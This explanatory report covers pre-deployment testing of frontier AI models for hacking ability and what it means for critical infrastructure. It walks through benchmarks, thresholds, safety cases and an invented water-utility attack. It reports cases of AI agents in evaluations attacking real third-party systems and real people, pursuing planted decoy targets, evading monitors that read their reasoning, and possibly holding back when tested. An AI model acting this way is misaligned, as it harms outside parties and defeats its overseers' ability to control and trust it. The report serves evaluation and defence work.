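# Pre-deployment testing of AI models for cyber threats and its role in protecting critical infrastructure

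## What is tested, by whom, and what it is meant to protect

Before an AI model's public release, pre-deployment testing for cyber threats measures how well the model can carry out cyberattacks. Developers test their own frontier models (the most capable current general-purpose models), and some give early access to government institutes and private testing firms. The results affect whether a developer releases a model and to whom, and they give defenders some warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

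Those defenders include the operators of critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, health, finance, transport and communications systems whose failure would seriously harm a society. Most of these operators will never test a frontier model themselves. Instead, they get a document published by someone else about how a model performed on software they may not own.

### From checkpoint to release

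Testing starts while a model is still in training. Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, and test the later ones on hacking tasks. OpenAI did this in early August 2026 with an unreleased model, Astra, and announced the result on 7 August. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, a level at which its own rules require extra protection. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and said it would work with government agencies and outside organisations to test the model.

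OpenAI's own tests were of two sorts. Automated benchmarks, which a program scores, gave Astra hundreds of tasks such as turning a known software flaw into a working break-in. OpenAI's security experts also put the model to work on a real browser and a real operating system in a laboratory, under a rule that they could supervise it for safety but offer no ideas. Astra broke into a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the written report that a developer publishes with a model.)

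An outside firm, Irregular, ran its own challenges against real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one its makers configured throughout to resist attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* notes that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model and the system card together two days later. The release came 27 days after the "cannot rule out" statement, including a delay to strengthen the protections. A small group of testers got access to the most advanced hacking abilities first, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

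In April 2026 Anthropic instead gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Its own scaling policy did not require this restriction. In the model's system card, Anthropic also conceded that its verdicts rely increasingly on subjective judgement, because the model scores too high on many of the objective tests for them to be informative. By November the company was selling one underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable as the version with strong cyber and biology safeguards, open to everyone, and Mythos as the version for organisations that apply and qualify. Release decisions therefore often involve choosing who gets which version.

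Testing time is short. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, estimates in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and that a closer look at a model near a danger level takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. By comparison, Astra's browser attack alone took 41 hours on a single target. The guide also recommends separating the people who run the tests from those who decide on release, so that project deadlines do not put direct pressure on the testers.

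Outside testers may also see an earlier version than customers do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recorded its observations on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. METR took no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The work covered AI research ability rather than hacking, but it provides an unusually clear record of what early access involves.

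### The government bodies

Two government bodies do most of the public testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the institute began by questioning chatbots and now runs simulated multi-step attacks. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that officials from across the government could take part, including in classified settings.

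This access depends largely on the developers' consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, the second such refusal by Anthropic within a month. AISI did later test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, at least for alignment.

Two other agencies work mainly with defenders. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations and runs Cyber Essentials, a scheme of basic protections to which AISI refers readers of its results. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues alerts to operators and keeps a public list of software flaws that attackers are already using.

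### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Astra has several layers of safeguards, the measures that keep a released model from helping an attacker. It is trained to refuse harmful requests. Separate programs scan conversations, and a second model blocks answers that break the rules. OpenAI can restrict or close the accounts of users who keep trying to get harmful help, and it relaxes some limits for security researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

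Capability tests usually run with some or all of these safeguards switched off, because testing only the public version can make a model look far less capable than it is. OpenAI reports results for Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw really does let someone in. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

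Refusals can even keep a model's score below a warning level. On a biology test in the same system card, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but it cannot be determined from the raw score. For this reason, CAISI disabled the system-level safeguards on closed American models when it compared them with the Chinese model Kimi K3.

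Safeguards can also fail. Someone may steal the model or find a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests that gets past the refusals. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. The model's underlying ability remains in each case, so testers try to measure it.

The resulting score better reflects what an approved user, or an attacker who has bypassed the safeguards, could do than what an anonymous customer could do on launch day. OpenAI treats it as a lower bound because better tools or longer runs might reveal more capability. The version tested can also vary within a single document. Unless otherwise noted, Anthropic tested the final version of Mythos Preview with safeguards, but some analyses used a "helpful only" version without them. Comparing two scores therefore requires checking which version produced each.

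Cyber capability testing covers attacks on other people's systems that someone could carry out with AI, or that an AI agent could carry out unasked. A separate branch of testing checks whether the model itself is secure, for example whether a malicious e-mail can hijack an AI assistant that reads it or whether a thief can copy the model.

### An attack on a water utility

Tarn Valley Water is an invented utility that supplies 30,000 people. Its office network connects the staff's laptops and handles e-mail and billing. This is information technology (IT), which stores and moves data. A second network, at the treatment plant, links the operators' screens to controllers, the small industrial computers that run the pumps and valves and set the chlorine dose. This is operational technology (OT), which acts on physical equipment. One engineer's workstation connects to both networks so that the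 office can get daily readings and the engineer can reach the plant's systems at night without driving there.

An attacker begins with reconnaissance, collecting staff names from the utility's website and looking for machines that can be reached from the internet. The attacker finds one, a gateway that staff use to log in from home. The gateway's software has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets a stranger in without a password. The attacker gains first access with an exploit, code that uses this flaw, and now has a foothold, one machine inside the office network.

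Many attackers get this far without an exploit. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, includes a case from February 2026 in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker got in with stolen login details, on devices that had weak passwords and no second login check.

The attacker spreads from the foothold, gathering passwords and moving from machine to machine until they reach the engineer's workstation. (AISI has built a simulated company network that covers the whole route from reconnaissance to takeover in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours.) In the last stage, the attacker does the damage. In the office, they could lock the billing system and demand a ransom. Through the workstation, they could stop pumps or change the chlorine dose, but that takes a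 different kind of knowledge. They would need to know which controller does what, what the plant will tolerate, and how soon an operator will notice and switch to manual control.

Suppose the gateway's maker learns of the flaw and publishes a patch, a corrected version of the software. Tarn Valley remains vulnerable until someone installs it, and may be worse off than before, since an attacker can study the patch to find the flaw. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks OpenAI used, puts a model in the attacker's position by giving it the patch and a description of the flaw and requiring it to produce the exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. No patch exists, so Tarn Valley can only limit where an intruder could go next. Astra found and used zero-days in both the browser and the operating-system tests, which weighed heavily in OpenAI's verdict.

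### Why infrastructure is a special case

Tarn Valley can patch its laptops overnight, but its controllers may be twenty years old and made by a company that has stopped issuing patches or gone out of business. Even if a patch exists, installing it may require stopping the treatment process, and the utility has no spare controller on which the engineer could test it first. Many older controllers also carry out any command they receive without checking who sent it. Keeping outsiders off the plant network therefore protects such equipment better than fixing individual flaws.

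The damage is also different, because a good backup can restore the billing system but can't repair a burst main or help people who have drunk badly treated water.

Companies and local authorities run much of this equipment and make the decisions about it, so a national agency that reads an alarming test result can often do little more than warn them. The manager at Tarn Valley has to pay for a new gateway from the same budget as pipes. One employee there looks after all the computers, while a large bank has a security team on duty around the clock. The United States has tens of thousands of separate water systems, most of them small.

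OpenAI lists disruption of industrial control systems and other critical infrastructure among the three catastrophes that Astra's safeguards must prevent, along with self-spreading attacks on widely used software and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. But the successful break-ins in the system card are into targets such as browsers, operating systems, phones and cloud databases, and none of the targets OpenAI describes is a plant controller. The results still matter for Tarn Valley, because its office uses browsers and operating systems, and an attacker would reach the plant through the office. They don't show what the model could do once it reached the plant.

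### The kinds of evidence

OpenAI's list of catastrophes is an example of threat modeling, in which experts work out who might attack what and which step a model could make easier. This work determines what gets tested. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, said that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them."

Most of the numbers come from controlled tests, which are useful because the tester knows the conditions and can repeat them with the next model. Their weakness, at least in AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, is that nobody was defending the network. GAO says there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing the offensive abilities of generative AI, so two testers' scores may not be comparable.

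Some tests have gone wrong in informative ways. Agents running one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations compromised the systems of a third party, the AI company Hugging Face. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access with help from NCSC, and resumed most of its work around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These accidents are few and were not designed as measurements, but they involved real systems.

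Attacks by criminals and states, such as the password campaign of February 2026, are the most direct evidence of harm. This evidence is incomplete, though, because investigators see only part of what happened and may have to guess how much the AI contributed.

The scarcest evidence is of test results leading someone to protect a system. Astra's browser run is a partial example. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. If they put a fix into an ordinary update, it will reach the laptops at a plant like Tarn Valley even though nobody there has read the system card, but the plant's controllers don't get such updates.

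## Which dangerous capabilities the tests look for

Nobody can test a model on every possible attack, so testers use threat modeling, starting from the harm they most want to prevent and working back to something they can measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the large developers do this.

### From a feared outcome to a test

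A developer picks a severe outcome, drawing on past disasters such as NotPetya (malware that spread through companies worldwide in 2017) and on workshops with security experts. It then specifies an attacker's skill, money and tools, and lists the steps the attacker would have to complete. Public catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, a list of techniques that real attackers use, help fill in these steps. The developer looks for the bottleneck, the step that currently stops this attacker or takes the most resources, and chooses a test to show whether a model removes it.

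For Tarn Valley Water, the invented utility, the outcome to prevent is several days without safe water. Losing the billing system would be harmful, but not a disaster on that scale. One possible attacker is a criminal with little training, a list of stolen passwords and a paid AI subscription. Another is a state hacking team with its own specialists.

Both the criminal and the state team have to go through the office network and the engineer's workstation to reach the plant. The criminal can probably get in already, because a stolen password is enough, but lacks the engineering knowledge to go further at the plant. The state team has specialists with that knowledge, but not many. If each utility takes them two weeks, they can attack about 25 a year.

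To test for the criminal's bottleneck, testers would run a controlled trial in which novices try to operate a replica of the plant, half with the model and half with only a search engine. For the state team's bottleneck, they would let the model attack a simulated network alone and record how often it succeeds and how much each success costs. Much of the evidence on Astra came from a test of finding zero-days in browsers, which provides little information about either bottleneck. That test would matter more if Tarn Valley had patched its gateway and required a second login check, because a zero-day would then be one of the few remaining ways in.

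The Frontier Model Forum notes that most developers' rules concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out expert, well-funded groups, which could do the greatest harm. The Forum does not settle how to compare a model that helps thousands of novices a little with one that lets a single group mount a very large attack.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, focuses on the stages of an attack that take attackers the most time, money or skill. The researchers derived seven typical attack sequences from more than 12,000 real cases involving the use of AI in cyberattacks and looked for these stages in them. They then assembled 50 challenges covering the whole sequence. They consider the main danger to be a model that makes one of the demanding stages quick, cheap or easy.

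Suppose that the criminal needs one day for reconnaissance at Tarn Valley, two to get in, five to spread and 60 to learn the plant. A model that halves the first three stages saves only four of the 68 days, and the attack is still hardly worth attempting, whereas one that cuts the last stage to ten days saves 50. Defenders can therefore use the framework to decide which stage to spend money on, which they can't do with a single overall score. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that earlier tests had neglected evasion (hiding from defenders) and persistence (keeping access for a long time). Their conclusion that the models of early 2025 were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough abilities is long out of date.

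### Six capabilities and their warning signs

The Frontier Model Forum lists five tasks to watch: planning an attack, producing a zero-day exploit, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target from start to finish without human help. A model that does these tasks significantly better than anything else an attacker could use is a warning sign. No single result establishes whether a model is dangerous, and the developers have not agreed on which combination of results would. The list omits avoiding detection and acting on operational technology (OT), both of which matter at a water plant.

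**Finding zero-days.** The warning sign is a model finding a serious, unknown flaw in well-maintained software without hints. Models could already do this before Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Astra's predecessor, tested without its release safeguards, found and exploited high-impact zero-days in several real systems. OpenAI did not rate that model Critical. Models now differ in how many such flaws they find and how well protected the software is.

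**Writing exploits.** These tests give a model an already described flaw to exploit. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen answers in its training data. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra still got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with much less text, and it also found and used two zero-days. Success on these newer flaws is a better warning than the ExploitBench score, and it means operators have less time to install a patch before attacks begin.

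**Running a long attack without help.** A model has this ability if, given a single instruction, it can take control of a network that has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7 of the 11 long scenarios that Irregular set it. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was solving Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in every run. Copies of a model can work on many utilities at once, which removes the state team's bottleneck at Tarn Valley, at least for the office network.

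**Avoiding detection.** Models have improved much more slowly at avoiding detection. On Irregular's short single-skill challenges, Astra averaged 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the average on exploitation rose from Sol's 85% to Astra's 100%. A worrying result would be an attack that reaches its goal in a network with working alarms before the defenders respond. The slow progress is somewhat reassuring for a bank whose security team would see the alarms, but less so for Tarn Valley, where nobody is watching at night and an intruder may not need to hide.

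**Acting on operational technology (OT).** Of the six developers whose rules the Frontier Model Forum compares, only Microsoft mentions critical infrastructure in its definition of dangerous cyber capability, and none mentions industrial controllers. A sensible warning sign would be a model that, given access to a simulated plant, works out what each controller does and pushes the process into an unsafe state before an operator would normally intervene. Reaching the engineer's workstation is not enough to show this capability.

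Some tests look for uplift, which is how much a model raises what low-skilled attackers can do. Measuring it properly takes human volunteers and a comparison group, which are hard to arrange when the whole test window may be a week or two. The warning sign is that novices using the model perform like people with clearly more training. Developers can test the model alone much faster with automated tests, but these don't measure whether a beginner would know what to ask for.

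### Developers' thresholds

A developer turns such signs into a threshold by deciding in advance which level of ability will oblige it to act. It could instead base the threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on the probability of serious harm, which is what matters but which nobody can estimate reliably. Most developers have settled on capability as a compromise.

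The Frontier Model Forum collected the definitions below in January 2026. The consequences come from the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Developers revise these documents often.

| Developer and level | Ability that meets the threshold | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks by automating either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Safeguards before release |
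| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, produces working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems; or, from one broad goal, devises and completes new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Safeguards before release and during development |
| Anthropic, cyber operations | Greatly strengthens or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Consultation with experts; possible limits on who gets access |
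| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Tighter security for the model; a written safety argument that company leaders must accept before general release |

These thresholds don't share a common scale. Amazon's assumes an attacker with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, while one branch of Microsoft's highest level assumes a low-skilled attacker, so a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. Words such as "significant" leave the decision to the developer's judgement. Meta's definition is easier to check because it includes the automated takeover of a company-sized network that is fully patched and requires a second login check, and a tester could build such a network.

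The word "hardened" has caused the most trouble in practice. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold partly because it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular agreed that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both can be right, since developers have little agreement on what counts as good protection. The dispute matters to a cloud provider, but much less to a plant whose controllers execute any command they receive.

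OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical in September. On 17 November it released two more Critical models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the everyday model GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's summary of its tests, which describes the pair as its most capable released models for cybersecurity. A successor that outperforms a Critical model was unlikely to receive a lower rating. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off from 10 to 13 November. It said the results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

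### The argument for release

After testing a model, a developer still has to show that the results justify releasing it. A safety case is a written argument for that conclusion, with evidence for every claim. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries use safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute), adapted the method to AI and cyberattacks. Developers can use its template to argue that a model adds no unacceptable risk because it lacks the relevant capabilities, even with every safeguard removed.

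The argument has four steps. The first is a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In one example, an AI system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Testers can't try this on a working water plant, so the second step is to substitute a proxy task, such as a set of hacking puzzles, and use experts or human trials to show that skill at the puzzles predicts skill at the real thing. The third step is to set up the tests, in which the model works alone, with a human supervisor, or as an assistant to novices. The fourth is to interpret the results. If no setting raises the non-expert to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice", the developer can infer from the proxy results that this risk is acceptable.

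Goemans and colleagues keep the testing manageable by choosing the easiest harmful attacks, since a model that can't help with those presumably can't help with harder ones. Nobody can list wholly new types of attack beforehand, so the developer has to monitor what happens after release and commit to revising the safety case. This is of limited use for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it.

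Any step in this argument can be wrong. If the risk models cover only office networks, they leave out Tarn Valley's plant. The puzzles may not represent the real tasks well. The easiest-first shortcut also assumes that models and people find the same things difficult, but Astra's scores of 100% on exploitation and 52% on evasion suggest that its abilities are less even than this implies. Under the template, the developer must write down such doubts, called defeaters, next to the claims they threaten.

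Underestimating a model's capabilities is more serious than overestimating them. Contamination makes a model look too capable, which leads to needless caution. But an argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability relies on low scores, and a model can also score low because it refused the task, had poor tools, or held back. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A failure by such a model would be weaker evidence of inability than the same failure by an older model.

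OpenAI can no longer make this argument for its strongest models. Goemans and colleagues name two arguments that could replace it. One is control, meaning that the model can't do the harm given the safeguards around it. The other is trustworthiness, meaning that the model could do the harm but reliably won't. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra in September wasn't set out as a formal safety case, but it used both arguments because the company had to address malicious users and the possibility that the model would attack something without being asked.

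To guard against malicious users, OpenAI relied on layers of safeguards and on restricting access to the most advanced abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards would have to block the remaining 8.5%. An attacker can also reword a refused request and try again, so the refusal rate isn't the chance of stopping a given attacker.

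The main evidence about the model's own conduct came from tests with decoys. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued the decoys in 56% of tests that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement under test conditions, though a model that avoided the targets only because they looked like decoys would produce the same result. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

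The November release rested on the same kind of argument. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and had tightened internal security against both misuse and unauthorised behaviour by the models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the company expected the stricter limits to hinder some legitimate security testing. But parts of OpenAI's evidence for control had weakened since September, even though its hacking evidence had become stronger. According to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, resistance to jailbreaks slipped during development, so OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters most, but grants that monitors which see both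 reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts for now.

A control argument also holds only while the developer keeps the model from being stolen. A thief would gain little by copying a model that can't carry out an attack, but a stolen copy of Astra would come without the conversation filters, account checks or monitors. The case for release therefore has to cover how the model's files are protected. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints among the restrictions that followed the Critical rating.

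## Tests of separate skills: hacking puzzles and flaws in real software

Many of the scores behind a developer's verdict on a model come from tests that give it one hacking problem at a time. Testers can easily repeat these tests on every new model, and a program can usually grade the answers. The tests don't require the model to find its way through a network or avoid detection, so a high score shows only that it has one of the skills needed for an attack.

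### Capture-the-flag puzzles

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking puzzle whose answer is a hidden string of text, the flag. To build one, a tester might set up a small website, leave a mistake in the code that checks passwords, and put a random string in a file that only the administrator can open. The model gets the site's address, a machine to run commands on, and the instruction to find the string. A program then compares the model's answer with the real string, so nobody has to judge the model's reasoning. Because the string is random, guessing it is practically impossible.

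Testers usually run each puzzle several times and average the results, so a model that succeeds in three of five attempts scores 60%. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. At 20% per attempt, it is about 67%. On a real network, however, the failed attempts might set off an alarm.

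Some suites also give partial credit. Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles, has a version that splits them into 171 ordered subtasks with known answers. *CT0* (2026) uses this version and counts every subtask equally, so a model that identifies a flaw but can't exploit it still earns some credit.

AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels by how much experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down a 70-task subset used for comparisons over time: 18 tasks for technical non-experts (such as data analysts), 25 for apprentices with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. The tasks cover skills such as breaking into websites, attacking weak encryption and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source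 code). Solving an expert puzzle means a model has done one task that normally takes a very experienced person, which doesn't show that it could do that person's job.

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. AISI gave each model an average of five attempts per task.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives Mythos Preview an expert score of 68.6% in AISI's later results for GPT-5.5, down from 73%. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The Decoder doesn't explain why the Mythos Preview score changed. The four later scores all match whole numbers of successes out of 105 (72, 75, 55 and 51), which would fit 21 expert tasks with five attempts each. The earlier 73% would then be 77 successes, five more than in the later results. If AISI reran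 the same tasks, luck could easily account for that gap, since the standard error of a score near 70% over 105 independent attempts is about 4.5 percentage points. AISI may also have changed the tasks. Either way, the results can't be used to rank GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which would be only three successes apart.

By then, the easier levels were no longer informative, because every frontier model had been solving all the basic tasks since at least February 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 99% at practitioner level.

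### Measuring ability in human hours

The percentage of puzzles a model solves in a fixed set can't rise much once the model solves nearly all of them, and it depends on how many hard puzzles the set contains. AISI therefore also tracks a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute estimates it.

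Every task first gets a human time. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then records how often a model succeeds at each task. Success generally falls as tasks get longer, so testers can fit an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, which makes going from 10 to 20 minutes the same size of step as going from 5 to 10 hours. In its simplest form it is

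p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The number a sets how well the model does on a one-minute task, and b sets how fast its success falls with each doubling of length. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. The odds of success are then 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a − b·log₂ t must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Solving for t gives

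t₈₀ = 2^((a − 1.39)/b)

AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes when limited to 2.5 million tokens (small units of text) per task. AISI would expect it to succeed four times in five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the suite. Values of a = 3.39 and b = 0.5, invented here for illustration, would produce this horizon, and the same curve reaches 50% at about 110 minutes. A model's published 50% horizon can therefore be several times longer than its 80% horizon.

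In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a horizon of 16 minutes would double three times in 14.1 months, to 128 minutes. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every 8 months, which would give only about 54 minutes over the same period (16 × 2^(14.1/8)). These sums are not forecasts, because AISI calls its exponential curve an imperfect model and not a prediction, and AISI places Sonnet 4.5 below the best hacking models of its time.

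Leaving out any one model changes the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimates of how long tasks take humans are a bigger concern. If experts had overestimated the time for every task by 50%, all the horizons would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would be unchanged. If they had overestimated only the long tasks, progress would look faster than it was. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has just a few human timings for those six.

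The suite then proved too easy to measure Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 precisely. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even under the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. The fit needs some failures on long tasks to locate the length at which success drops to 80%. With almost none, a horizon of 15 hours may fit the results about as well as one of 50 hours. AISI could see that both models had beaten its earlier trends, but it couldn't tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

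AISI's newer *More compute, more capability* estimates the 80% horizon at the frontier at roughly two hours under the old token cap and 14 hours with 50 million tokens per task. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher cap, which would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months. The 14-hour estimate warrants caution because it exceeds the longest task AISI had earlier reported, which was 12 hours, and so presumably depends on extending the curve beyond the tasks.

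Other researchers have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals and estimated that the length of tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeed half the time on tasks that take people about three hours. *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), which used five benchmarks, had earlier reported a doubling time of roughly five months, but put the best models of mid-2025 at only six minutes by the same measure. All these studies measure difficulty by how long a task takes people, so their agreement can't rule out an error in that assumption, and models do struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly.

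### From a flaw to a working exploit

Each hacking puzzle contains an exploitable flaw that was put there on purpose. Real software may run to millions of lines, and even an expert can't always tell whether a flaw in it can be exploited.

An attacker may have to do three separate jobs: find a flaw, trigger it and exploit it. For example, a program that opens pictures might set aside memory based on the width recorded in each file. Finding the flaw means noticing that the program never checks whether that width is correct. Triggering it means making a file with a false width, so that the program writes beyond the memory it set aside and probably crashes. Exploiting it means controlling what the program writes, and where, until it runs the attacker's commands. Standard defences make exploitation much harder. One of them moves code and data to random addresses whenever the program starts, so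 the attacker doesn't know where they are.

Skill at finding flaws is hard to score because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a program. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) had AI agents search 431 open-source projects. The agents found 25 zero-days, but the researchers couldn't tell what share of all the flaws this was.

The main test measures whether a model can trigger a known flaw. It uses 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects. The model gets the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. The input counts only if it crashes the unrepaired version and not the repaired one, which excludes most crashes from unrelated bugs. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. In 2025, GPT-5 completed 22% of the tasks with extended reasoning and 7.7% without it.

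That score is long out of date. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) noted in *ExploitGym* that frontier models were doing well on many of the earlier benchmarks by May 2026. They introduced a test of the third job, with 898 tasks based on real flaws. The model receives an input that already triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into a working exploit. The testers put a flag where the model can reach it only by running code with rights it shouldn't have.

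A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the intended flaw. In the more common kind of mismatch, a model noticed a better flaw near the one it had been given and used that instead. ExploitGym counts such an attempt as a failure so that it can compare models on the same flaws, even though the exploit would still serve an attacker's purpose.

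The main results come from runs with standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Software | Tasks | Mythos Preview: defences off, then on | GPT-5.5: defences off, then on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107, then 25 | 71, then 10 |
| V8 (the browser component introduced earlier) | 185 | 38, then 17 | 27, then 3 |
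| Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) | 193 | 12, then 3 | 22, then 8 |
| All | 898 | 157, then 45 | 120, then 21 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, but 29% of Mythos Preview's still worked, as did about one in six of GPT-5.5's. With the defences off, GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks, and none of the remaining models solved more than 15. One of GPT-5.4's successes began with a five-line input that caused only a harmless error in the normal version of V8. The model found a way to read memory that should have been off limits, and from there it took control of the program. The exploit failed when the testers turned the defences back on.

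These results come from one attempt per task under a time limit. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. A time limit can therefore lead testers to underestimate the better model while making little difference to the weaker one's results.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object to marking exploits as pass or fail, because a model that can crash a program and one that can almost control it would both score zero. Their benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, with its usual defences on, and gives the model the patch for each flaw. It divides the work into 16 steps in five groups: reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining limited control of memory inside V8's protective barrier, getting past that barrier, and running code of the model's choice.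 To test whether an exploit can read forbidden memory, the grading program hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it.

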